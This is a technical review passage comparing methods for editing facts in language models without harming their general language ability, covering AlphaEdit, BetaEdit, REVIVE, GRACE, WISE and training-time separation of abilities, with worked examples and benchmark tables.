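AlphaEdit is designed to prevent leakage, but it can leak more than MEMIT, which tolerates some. Suppose there are 100 stored keys, half of them (1, 0.04) and half (1, −0.04). The eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ are then 100 and 0.16. Because these numbers are only illustrative, let the cut-off be 2 instead of 0.01. AlphaEdit treats the second eigenvalue as zero, so it does nothing to limit leakage in that direction. It makes the same edit as before, r(0, 1.25), which shifts the output for every stored key by 0.05. MEMIT penalizes even small disturbances, so it makes a smaller edit, about r(0.001, 1). This shifts the outputs for the stored keys by about 0.04 but achieves only 80% of the intended change.

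A shift 0.05 times the size of one intended change is harmless by itself. Over a thousand edits, such shifts would add up to about 1.6 times the size of one intended change if they pointed in unrelated directions, and to 50 times if they all pointed the same way.

The cut-off also puts rare constructions and words at particular risk. Suppose that 99 stored keys are (1, 0) and one, from a rare construction, is (0, 1). The eigenvalues are 99 and 1. With the same cut-off of 2, AlphaEdit treats the eigenvalue of 1 as zero, and its edit r(0, 1.25) shifts the output for the rare key by more than the intended change to the fact. AlphaEdit puts edits in the directions that the sample uses least, and a direction that matters only for a rare construction is likely to be one of them.

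Suresh and Hariharan extended AlphaEdit to 10,000 edits. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. A model that always chose the same one of four options would score about 0.1. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Llama's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

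Suresh and Hariharan also tested whether the edits themselves held. After 5,000 edits, all four of their models scored between 46% and 52% on edit success, rephrased questions and neighbouring facts, which is what guessing would produce. After 10,000, GPT-J was back to 98% edit success. They leave open whether this recovery is real. GPT-J's GLUE scores declined only gradually over the same edits, so a fault in the test at 5,000 edits seems more likely than a model that collapsed and then recovered.

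### BetaEdit's remedy

Liu and colleagues make two changes to AlphaEdit. The first puts back the term that AlphaEdit had dropped, so that an edit pays for any leakage that the imperfect projection allows:

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(λ₂I + (K₁K₁ᵀ + λ₁K₀K₀ᵀ)P)⁻¹

Here λ₂ keeps the calculation stable, and λ₁ controls how strongly leakage is penalized. In the example with 100 stored keys, setting λ₁ to 1 and leaving out λ₂ gives r(0, 1), which is almost the same as MEMIT. The first change therefore applies MEMIT's compromise within the directions that AlphaEdit permits.

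The second change protects earlier edits more strongly. Liu and colleagues add the keys of all earlier edits to the stored keys and recompute P from the enlarged set. Doing this after every edit would take too long, so they do it every 1,000 edits.

The comparison used Llama 3 8B, edited one fact at a time, and MEMIT was also made to take account of earlier edits. An edit counted as successful only if the new answer was the model's most probable one, which is a stricter criterion than in the earlier tests. ZsRE is a set of factual questions with true answers.

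| Method | CounterFact, 5,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 5,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 87.1% | 0% | 97.0% | 93.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 0% | 0% | 84.2% | 0% |
| BetaEdit | 89.0% | 73.2% | 97.4% | 96.6% |

With BetaEdit, the model's MMLU score was still 57.4% after 10,000 CounterFact edits, compared with about 60% after 300. In the runs where BetaEdit had one part removed and the model collapsed, the score was 10%, which is what always choosing the same option gives. The results for Qwen3 4B were similar. In GPT-J, AlphaEdit did almost as well as BetaEdit on CounterFact. After 10,000 edits, 82.6% were successful with AlphaEdit and 86.0% with BetaEdit. GPT-J's MMLU score was around 25% throughout, about what guessing gives, so it cannot show whether general ability survived.

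BetaEdit did not prevent all the damage. The share of neighbouring CounterFact questions that Llama answered correctly fell from 21.8% to 10.2%. The falling success rate may mean that the method was also running out of free directions. Each protected edit can use up one, so 10,000 edits could use up 10,000 of at most 14,336.

MEMIT outlasted AlphaEdit on Llama, which is surprising because Fang and colleagues had found AlphaEdit far better at 2,000 edits. Editing one fact at a time instead of a hundred may explain part of the reversal, but the projection itself may also do harm. When Liu and colleagues kept the penalty for leakage but protected earlier edits only in the ordinary way, without recomputing P, Llama collapsed within 5,000 edits on both datasets. MEMIT, which uses essentially the same objective without the projection, was still working at that point. Edits confined to a fixed set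 of directions may interfere with one another. However, the two runs may have used different penalty strengths, so the comparison is not clean.

Protecting earlier edits seems to matter more than projecting away from Wikipedia text. Liu and colleagues prove that, if successive edits do not cancel one another, accounting for earlier keys reduces the total change to the weights. In a matched control, MEMIT avoided the keys of randomly chosen facts instead of those it had edited. This reduced the total change somewhat, but edit success suffered. When they added BetaEdit's recomputed projection to MEMIT and two similar methods, all three survived 10,000 edits.

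The protection also depends on which token's key the editor uses. All these methods use the key at the last token of the subject, which differs between subjects. When Liu and colleagues instead used the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", the keys overlapped heavily and every model collapsed within 2,000 edits. They expect similar trouble when several edits concern the same subject or when a fact doesn't fit a simple triple.

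Merging edits from different sources can also break the protection. Sugawara and Okada simulated ten institutions that each used AlphaEdit to make 500 edits to GPT-2 XL and then merged their changes. Each institution's change stayed within the permitted directions, but a standard merging formula multiplied each change by a different matrix, which moved up to 14% of the merged change outside those directions. Edit success was 17 points lower than when all the edits were made in one place. A plain average of the changes would have stayed within the permitted directions, as does a merging formula that Sugawara and Okada designed for AlphaEdit.

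### REVIVE and the strongest directions

Zhang and colleagues, who developed REVIVE, choose the protected directions from the weights, without any sample of text. They use singular value decomposition, which writes any table of weights as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each part takes the input's component along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. The vᵢ are at right angles to one another, as are the uᵢ, and the singular values σᵢ are ordered from largest to smallest. The first few parts make up the dominant singular subspace.

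To measure how much general ability these parts carry, the researchers rebuilt the feed-forward tables of Llama 3 8B from only the strongest ones. When those parts accounted for 5% of the sum of the σᵢ (which they call energy), the model recovered about 62.6% of its original performance on four GLUE tasks. Guessing could give a similar result, since it would recover 62.5% on a yes-or-no task if the intact model scored 80%. But collapsed models often score near zero on these tasks because they give no usable answer, so the rebuilt model had at least kept enough language ability to respond.

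REVIVE protects the smallest number k of leading parts whose singular values add up to a chosen share τ of the total. It takes an edit ΔW that another method has computed, and writes it in terms of the same directions:

ΔW = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where αᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀΔWvⱼ

It then drops every term that reads from or writes to a protected direction:

ΔW_safe = Σ αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, over i > k and j > k only

Suppose that W multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, and that REVIVE protects the first. The plain edit for the key (0.6, 0.8) is r(0.6, 0.8), where r now has two coordinates, r₁ and r₂. The filter removes three of the edit's four entries and leaves only 0.8r₂. The output for the key (1, 0) therefore doesn't change, as with AlphaEdit. But the output for the new key changes by only 0.64r₂ in the second coordinate and not at all in the first, because REVIVE doesn't enlarge the remaining edit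 to make up the difference, as AlphaEdit would. With thousands of directions and few of them protected, the shortfall should be much smaller, and a method such as MEMIT can make up part of it in later layers.

The edits did still work in practice. Zhang and colleagues applied 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in rounds of 100, with and without the filter:

| Method | CounterFact, new answer preferred | ZsRE, new answer given | CounterFact fluency |
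|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 62.3% | 0.1% | 522 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6% | 83.5% | 603 |
| RECT | 60.2% | 0% | 442 |
| RECT with REVIVE | 92.7% | 84.2% | 600 |

Without the filter, MEMIT and RECT scored close to zero on GLUE after 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit collapsed after 8,000. The filtered methods kept an average of 86% of the model's original GLUE performance after 10,000 edits. Zhang and colleagues also tested up to 20,000 edits on CounterFact, where the filter raised edit success by an average of 75% and fluency by 53%, relative to the same methods without it.

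### Language directions or the most used ones

Zhang and colleagues argue that sequential editing ruins a model by corrupting its dominant directions. Their evidence is that, as the model failed over the 20 rounds of MEMIT edits, these directions gradually turned until, by the last round, they were almost at right angles to their original positions.

The timing does not fit perfectly, because general ability deteriorated rapidly after the tenth round, but the dominant subspace as a whole did not become sharply less similar to the original until after about the fifteenth. The edits also become enormous, which may cause both changes. In one GPT-J weight matrix, 2,000 MEMIT edits raised the square root of the sum of squared weights from 106 to 5,590. The sum of the weights' absolute values only doubled, so most of the growth must have gone into a small number of huge entries, and the matrix's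 strongest directions are then bound to be those of the edits.

REVIVE kept the same measure at 154 after 2,000 edits and 163 after 10,000, so it might work because it keeps the table small rather than because it protects the right directions. Running MEMIT with edits that are equally small but not filtered would help to distinguish these explanations. Liu and colleagues tried something close to this by doubling MEMIT's λ, which shrinks every edit. The weights grew more slowly, but the edits were less successful, so small size is probably not the whole explanation.

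The best evidence that the directions matter is the disturbance test described earlier, in which disturbances of equal total size did far more harm along the strongest directions than along the weakest. But the disturbances were more concentrated in the strongest group, because Zhang and colleagues divided the directions into ten groups with equal energy, which left the strongest group with the fewest directions. If that group had 100 directions and the weakest had 2,500, each direction in the strongest group would have received a disturbance five times as large.

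Even a perfectly matched test would not show that these are language directions. Adding Δ to W shifts the output for a key by Δk, and this shift doesn't depend on how strongly W amplifies anything. A disturbance along vᵢ does harm only to the extent that real keys lie along vᵢ. The finding that strong directions are fragile is therefore what we would expect if they were simply the directions that the model uses most, for every purpose. (Disturbing the strongest output directions also does the most harm, which suggests that later layers rely heavily on them too.)

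GLUE scores can't settle the question, because any general breakdown would lower them. The test for selective harm suggested earlier for the core linguistic region would work here too, with mild disturbances instead of deletions. The test should also disturb weaker directions that carry as much of the model's ordinary activity. Without such a test, the simpler explanation, that these are the directions the model uses most, seems more likely.

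An editor who wants to prevent collapse should protect these directions on either account, but which account is right matters for smaller damage. If the protected directions are merely the most used, REVIVE leaves rare words and constructions unprotected, much as AlphaEdit's cut-off does.

### Choosing between the two

AlphaEdit and BetaEdit protect the directions that a sample of text uses, while REVIVE protects the directions that the weights amplify.

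| | AlphaEdit and BetaEdit | REVIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Keys from about 100,000 text samples for each edited layer | The weights alone |
| What stays the same | Outputs for the stored keys, apart from leakage | The table's response along its k strongest directions |
| What remains open | Text unlike the sample, and directions that the sample seldom uses | All weaker directions, whatever they do |
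| Extra computation | One decomposition per layer, or one every 1,000 edits for BetaEdit | One decomposition per layer before every update |

REVIVE guarantees that an input lying entirely along the protected directions will produce exactly the same output after an edit. No real key lies entirely along those directions, though, and the edit can change what the table does with the key's other components. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers real text, but it is approximate and weakens with each edit.

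AlphaEdit needs more memory than REVIVE. For Llama 3 8B, its matrix P has 14,336 × 14,336 entries, or about 820 megabytes per layer at four bytes each, which is three and a half times the size of the table it protects. Once AlphaEdit has computed P, using it adds almost no time to each edit. REVIVE stores no such matrix, but it must decompose the current table before each update, so the same number of edits takes longer one at a time than in batches of 100.

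REVIVE and AlphaEdit can also be combined. When Zhang and colleagues applied REVIVE to AlphaEdit's edits, the success rate on rephrased CounterFact questions after 10,000 edits to Llama rose from 57% to 90%, and the fluency score rose from 506 to 616.

AlphaEdit lets an editor protect something in particular, such as a second language or a rare construction, by adding text that contains it to the sample. The text must be repeated often enough to raise the corresponding directions above the cut-off, which leaves fewer free directions for the edit. REVIVE does not allow this because its protected set depends only on the weights.

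## Whether protection can be complete

An editor who claims to have protected a model completely could mean any of three things:

1. Frozen weights: no weight in the protected set changes.
2. Unchanged outputs: the model's predictions stay the same on a given body of text.
3. Undiminished ability: the model loses no general language ability on any text.

Freezing some of a model's weights doesn't guarantee that its outputs will stay the same or that its ability won't diminish. For example, suppose a model has only two weights and its output is w₂·w₁·x, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3. If the editor freezes w₂ and the edit moves w₁ to 1.1, the output changes from 3x to 3.3x. Freezing weights isn't necessary to preserve outputs either, since an edit that halves w₂ to 1.5 and doubles w₁ to 2 leaves the output at 3x for every input.

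Whether an edit appears to leave other outputs unchanged depends on which outputs the editor checks. *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (2026) shows this for knowledge-graph models, which rank possible answers to a query instead of writing text. In one test of 300 corrections, none did damage under one definition of what should stay the same, but 243 did under another definition that covered the other answers to the same query.

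An editor wants the model's language ability to be undiminished, which still allows some outputs to change. A model that gives "are" a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.8, for example, still gets the agreement right. But the ability has to hold across all text, which nobody can test. The three main reasons to doubt that an edit can achieve this are that facts and grammar share units, no sample contains the whole of a language, and some edits are about language itself.

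### Overlapping keys

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out when a series of ROME-style edits would do no damage at all. In the working version of ROME, editing the key k shifts the output for another key k′ by the intended change multiplied by

p = kᵀC⁻¹k′ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C is the sum of kkᵀ over the stored keys. The shift is zero only if the two keys are at right angles after a rescaling that depends on C. A layer of Llama 3 8B has room for at most 14,336 keys that are all at right angles to one another. If it stores more than that, some keys must overlap, an arrangement known as superposition.

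The researchers calculated p for every pair among 128 facts in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some overlap. In the first layer of GPT-J, the overlap between Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky was 1.00. If an edit to that layer changes Mayakovsky's native language to French, the model also gives French as Bukovsky's native language.

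Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning, since both men were native speakers of Russian. But "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had an overlap of 1.00. A simpler explanation is that the names in each pair end in the same token. The key comes from the last token of the name, and the first layer has done little to combine that token with the earlier ones. Editing methods usually change later layers, so these are extreme cases.

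They also report that larger models have less overlap. Their main measure is kurtosis, which describes how sharply peaked and heavy-tailed a distribution is. But kurtosis doesn't depend on scale, so multiplying every overlap by ten would leave it the same. Their plots are better evidence, because the values for larger models lie closer to zero.

Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition makes lossless editing impossible. This is true if "lossless" means that the layer's output stays exactly the same for every stored key. It doesn't follow that the model loses an ability, because a small shift in the output changes an answer only if the second choice was almost as likely. The 128 facts also aren't direct evidence about grammar. The evidence that grammar and facts share parts of the model comes from other results, such as the finding that every grammar circuit uses every feed-forward layer,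 and the SIMU experiment, in which the forget and retain data shared 89% of critical neurons.

### Varying the entanglement

Sharing could be common without causing the damage. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by training six models that differed in how much two kinds of knowledge overlapped. Each model had 254 million weights and was trained on the English Wikipedia, where about 3.7% of the text was about biology. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology.

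They used selective gradient masking (SGTM). Training on biology articles updated only the reserved weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles updated all the weights. The six models used this method for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training and ordinary training before that.

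By three measures, more masking gave more separation between the models' activity on biology and their activity on other text. The researchers then made every model unlearn biology by three methods, which used no information about how the models had been trained. They compared the damage to performance on other text at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5.

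| Unlearning method | How it works | Damage to other text, most entangled model compared with most separated ones |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | Raises the loss on biology and lowers it on other text | About 4 times as much |
| RMU | Pushes activity on biology in random directions and holds other activity steady | About 4 times as much |
| WDR | Trains on other text and pushes the weights away from their old values | About 1.3 times as much |

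For WDR, the margins of error overlapped, so the difference may be due to chance. For RMU, the damage was tiny in every model, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones. The six masking levels were also closer to two groups, because the models with up to 40% masking were similar to one another, as were those with 60% or more.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, since masking may alter other properties of the model. For example, masking is designed to concentrate knowledge of biology in a few weights, which might make that knowledge easier to remove even if its representations were no more separate than before. The experiment is still the most direct evidence that entanglement causes some of the damage, but it covers only biology and the rest of Wikipedia, and the researchers did not test grammar.

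Medicine, chemistry and earth science are the nearest equivalent to the language an editor forgets to protect, because they are close to biology and the unlearning methods used no articles on them. With WGA, damage to these subjects was also about four times as great in the most entangled model as in the separated ones. With RMU, the damage followed no clear order across the models.

### Language outside the sample

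Every method that guarantees unchanged outputs does so only for particular text. *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (2020), a theoretical paper, argues that this limit is general. Continual learning means learning a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. Doing this optimally requires perfect memory of the past and is in general NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The result doesn't rule out good approximations. It may help explain why methods that store old examples have usually beaten methods that only penalize weight changes.

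An editor's sample is a very incomplete record of the language. For example, the construction in "Surprising though I know it may be" occurs about once in 120 million sentences, so a random sample would need about 360 million sentences to have a 95% chance of including it even once. Even then, a single example would probably fall below AlphaEdit's cut-off.

Adding examples by hand helps only with the constructions the editor thinks of. The low overlap between grammar circuits suggests that many of the others rely on different parts of the model from common constructions, so protecting the common ones may not protect them.

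Small languages raise the same problem on a larger scale. Even the 30 languages that Zhang and colleagues tested are a tiny share of the world's. An editor also can't safely assume that protecting English will protect other languages, because in tests by Farashah and colleagues, unlearning in English did the most harm to Indonesian.

### Edits about language

Suppose a model wrongly treats the Italian footballer Andrea Pirlo as a woman. Correcting this should change "herself" to "himself" in sentences about him. Grammar tests such as BLiMP include this kind of agreement, and protecting everything involved in pronoun gender might stop the correction from working.

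An edit can change the information about one name without changing the rule that a pronoun matches the gender of its noun. But a circuit found by comparing male and female names will contain both the rule and the information about names, so the editor would have to separate them.

An edit that changes what "dirge" means is a harder case, because it changes formal competence itself, as Mahowald and colleagues define it. The obvious solution is to exempt the target of the edit from protection. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a perfect edit as one after which the model gives the new answer for every input within the edit's scope and its old answer for everything else.

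But someone has to decide where the scope of an edit ends. A new meaning for a word should affect definitions, paraphrases, translations and any conclusion that depends on the word, while sentences that use the word in an older sense should stay the same. Ren and colleagues test separately for "portability", which is whether an edit carries over to its consequences. A portable edit has to change many outputs, and a simple test for unrelated changes might count some of those changes as damage.

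Even if the scope of an edit is clear, changing one table of weights cannot always match it. Suppose two rephrasings of a question have the keys a and b, and an unrelated question has the key (a + b)/2. An edit that shifts the output for both a and b by r must also shift the output for the unrelated question by (r + r)/2 = r. Exact coincidences like this should be rare with thousands of coordinates, but partial ones may not be. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), presents a more general result that perfect locality and perfect generalization are incompatible.

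### Formal bounds on damage

Some unlearning methods come with proofs that they will not harm performance on the retain data. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) proves that a small update leaves the retain loss unchanged if and only if the update is at right angles to all the gradients of that loss. *PURGE* (2026) removes the part of each unlearning update that would raise the retain loss.

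Both guarantees hold only to first order, meaning that they treat the loss as a straight line over each step. In the single-weight model with loss ½(θ − 2)², the gradient at θ = 2 is zero, so a first-order guarantee permits any update, but moving the weight to 3 raises the loss from 0 to 0.5. Smaller steps reduce the error because the gradient is no longer zero after the first step, and the constraint begins to limit updates. *PURGE* also acknowledges errors from two features of its training procedure, and therefore stops training when the retain loss exceeds a set budget.

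Ren and colleagues ask where an edit must do the most damage. For each direction of a layer's activity, they divide the shift the edit causes by the typical size of the activity along that direction. A shift of 0.01 is negligible if the activity is usually around 10, but it is ten times the normal signal if the activity is usually around 0.001. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the strongest direction is about 128 million times as strong as the weakest.

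Ren and colleagues found that a single edit often exceeds the normal signal in many of the weakest directions. This could matter for rare constructions, which might depend on directions that the model seldom uses. But the weakest directions might do nothing, and Ren and colleagues do not claim that they carry meaning. In their tests, ten ROME edits did little harm to a similar model, so exceeding the normal signal in some directions does not by itself mean that a model has lost ability.

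*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) gives a stricter result for models that generate images. It assumes that a model's outputs change smoothly with its internal activity. Under that assumption, an edit that removes a concept robustly must move this activity by at least some minimum distance, which limits how well the edit can preserve concepts that share the same region. The limit applies to every removal method that satisfies the paper's assumptions. None of these papers proves a limit on how much general language ability a language model can lose.

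### Accepting a stated loss

Even if no guarantee covers all text, an editor can state how much damage is acceptable and test whether an edit stays within that limit. For example, if 30,000 sentences drawn at random from ordinary text show no failures, the editor can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such text is below one in 10,000.

KL divergence gives another useful limit. If the divergence between the old and new predictions at some position is at most 0.02, the probability of any given set of next tokens has changed by at most 0.1 there. (The general rule, Pinsker's inequality, is that the change is at most the square root of half the divergence.)

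Both limits apply only to the kind of text that the editor tested. A model could fail every time on a construction that occurs once in 120 million sentences and still pass the first test. The tolerance should therefore include separate limits for each language and each category of grammar, such as a maximum drop of two points in any BLiMP category. For most purposes that would probably be enough, since people also make occasional mistakes with rare constructions.

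### Storing edits outside the original weights

Another way to limit the damage is to leave the original weights unchanged and store the edits separately. GRACE, the method introduced in *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), attaches a list of corrections to one layer of the model.

1. To correct an answer, GRACE stores the activity entering the layer as a key.
2. It then trains a replacement for the layer's output that makes the model give the right answer.
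3. Each key has a radius. If the activity for a new input falls within the radius of its nearest key, the model uses the stored replacement. Otherwise the original layer runs as usual.
4. If a later edit falls close to an existing key, GRACE widens the radius when the two answers are the same. When they differ, it gives each key a radius of half the distance between them.

For an input outside every radius, the model carries out exactly the same computation as before the edit, so its outputs and abilities on that input are unchanged. No method that changes shared weights can guarantee this for unseen text. It is still unclear how often unrelated text falls within a radius.

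| Model and task | Edits | Score on original test data | Score on the edits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, questions | 1,000 | 0.72 → 0.69 | 0.96 |
| BERT, classifying court cases | 381 | 0.99 → 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL, perplexity (lower is better) | 1,392 | 15.98 → 15.84 | 7.14 |

The changes in the third column must come from inputs that fell within a radius, since inputs outside every radius give exactly the old result. Performance fell most on the court cases, probably because the classification rules had changed over the years, so a new case could closely resemble an old one but need a different label. GPT-2 XL's perplexity hardly changed, while ordinary training on the same corrections raised it to 1,449.

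GRACE's edits generalize poorly. If the radius is small, a correction doesn't apply when someone rephrases the question, and if it is large, the correction also applies to unrelated inputs. WISE is designed to avoid this by storing edits in a full copy of one feed-forward output table. For each input, it measures how much the edited copy's output differs from the original's, and the model uses the copy if the difference exceeds a threshold. Training makes the difference large for the edited questions and small for unrelated ones.

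Wang, Li and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 2 7B after 1,000 edits, using factual questions from ZsRE:

| Method | Edits remembered | Rephrased questions answered | Unrelated answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one edit at a time | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| MEMIT, edits written together | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| GRACE | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

WISE retained fewer edits than GRACE but answered far more of the rephrased questions correctly. Its protection depends entirely on the threshold, because any unrelated sentence that scores above it goes through the edited copy. The perfect score for preserving unrelated answers comes from short factual questions, so it is weak evidence about running text.

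Side memories are also least suited to edits about language. To give a common word a new meaning, the side memory would have to be active wherever the word occurs, so protection would be exact on much less text.

A side network can also repair damage. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B that had lost general ability through training on a special subject. They trained a second model to generate a small correction network for each damaged model, with a gate that should open on general prompts and close on prompts about the special subject. In their main test, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the original general score and kept 99.5% of the score on the special subject. When the gate closes, the specialized model runs unchanged, which protects the new skill. General ability is restored only approximately, and its 15 tests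 include mathematics and programming, so the average could hide lasting damage to language ability.

### Adding new capacity

In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) enlarge the model by duplicating every neuron in a feed-forward layer and halving the outgoing weights. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of 6 contributes 12. Once it is duplicated, the neuron and its copy each contribute 2 × 3 = 6, so the total is still 12. The enlarged model therefore produces the same outputs as the old one when training begins. In the main version of the method, they then freeze all the original weights and train only the copies.

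The proof covers only the starting point. If training raises the copy's outgoing weight from 3 to 3.5, the total becomes 13 for every input that activates the neuron to the same degree. No gate switches the new weights off, so freezing the original weights does not guarantee unchanged outputs, as in the example with w₁ and w₂. When Adila and colleagues froze a model's original layers and added new ones that started at zero, the model still forgot badly, and it forgot more with each layer they added.

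Duplication worked much better in practice. Gemma 3 1B was trained on tasks such as translation and science questions, then tested for what it retained with WinoGrande, a common-sense test of which noun a sentence refers to. With duplication and frozen originals, the model learned about as well as with ordinary training, and its WinoGrande score changed by no more than about two points. A check on a model with four billion weights gave similar results.

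Ordinary training on translation reduced the WinoGrande score almost to zero, probably because the model had stopped giving answers in the expected form. WinoGrande was the only test of retention, and it may measure whether a model still follows the format as much as whether it retains language or knowledge. The model's internal processing also changed. Of the ten attention heads that mattered most for translation before training, only five were still in the top ten after protected training, compared with three after ordinary training.

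Duplicating every feed-forward layer increases the number of weights in the model by about 60%. Duplicating only nine or ten well-chosen layers worked as well and added about half as many weights. Repeating the process for every new task would soon make the model much larger.

### Separating abilities during training

The masking method in the entanglement experiment was designed to keep abilities separate from the start. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced it so that developers could remove a whole subject by deleting the reserved weights after training. It gave a better balance between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge than earlier methods of the same kind.

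*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to an existing mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has several parallel feed-forward components, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Among the experts, text about the hazardous subject updates only a target set. The method blocks these target experts on general text, so the original experts learn to process that text without them. The attention layers, the embeddings and the experts that serve every token stay frozen. But both kinds of text update the routers, and the original experts also change, so the method does not guarantee that the model's outputs stay the same or that its general ability is undiminished.

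Separation requires someone to decide in advance what to separate. That is reasonable for a dangerous subject, but not for the thousands of facts that will go out of date. Language is also hard to isolate, because masking relies on some training text that doesn't involve the ability being isolated, and all text involves language. A developer would instead have to put particular subjects in removable parts of the model and leave language in the shared parts.

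### The models tested

Researchers have looked for language-related parts in much larger models than those they have used to test protection. Han and colleagues located neurons in models with up to 123 billion weights, and Wu and colleagues did so in models with up to 72 billion. The protected edits described above all used models with about eight billion weights or fewer, and the entanglement experiment used one with 254 million. Liu and colleagues tested BetaEdit on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 2025 model that is one of the newest in the protection experiments.

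Larger models might be easier to protect because their wider layers offer more directions and because Hu and colleagues' plots suggest that facts overlap less in larger models. But larger models also store more facts and handle more languages, which could use up the extra directions. Repeating one protected edit on several sizes of a single model family, with the same tests and matched controls, would show which effect is stronger.
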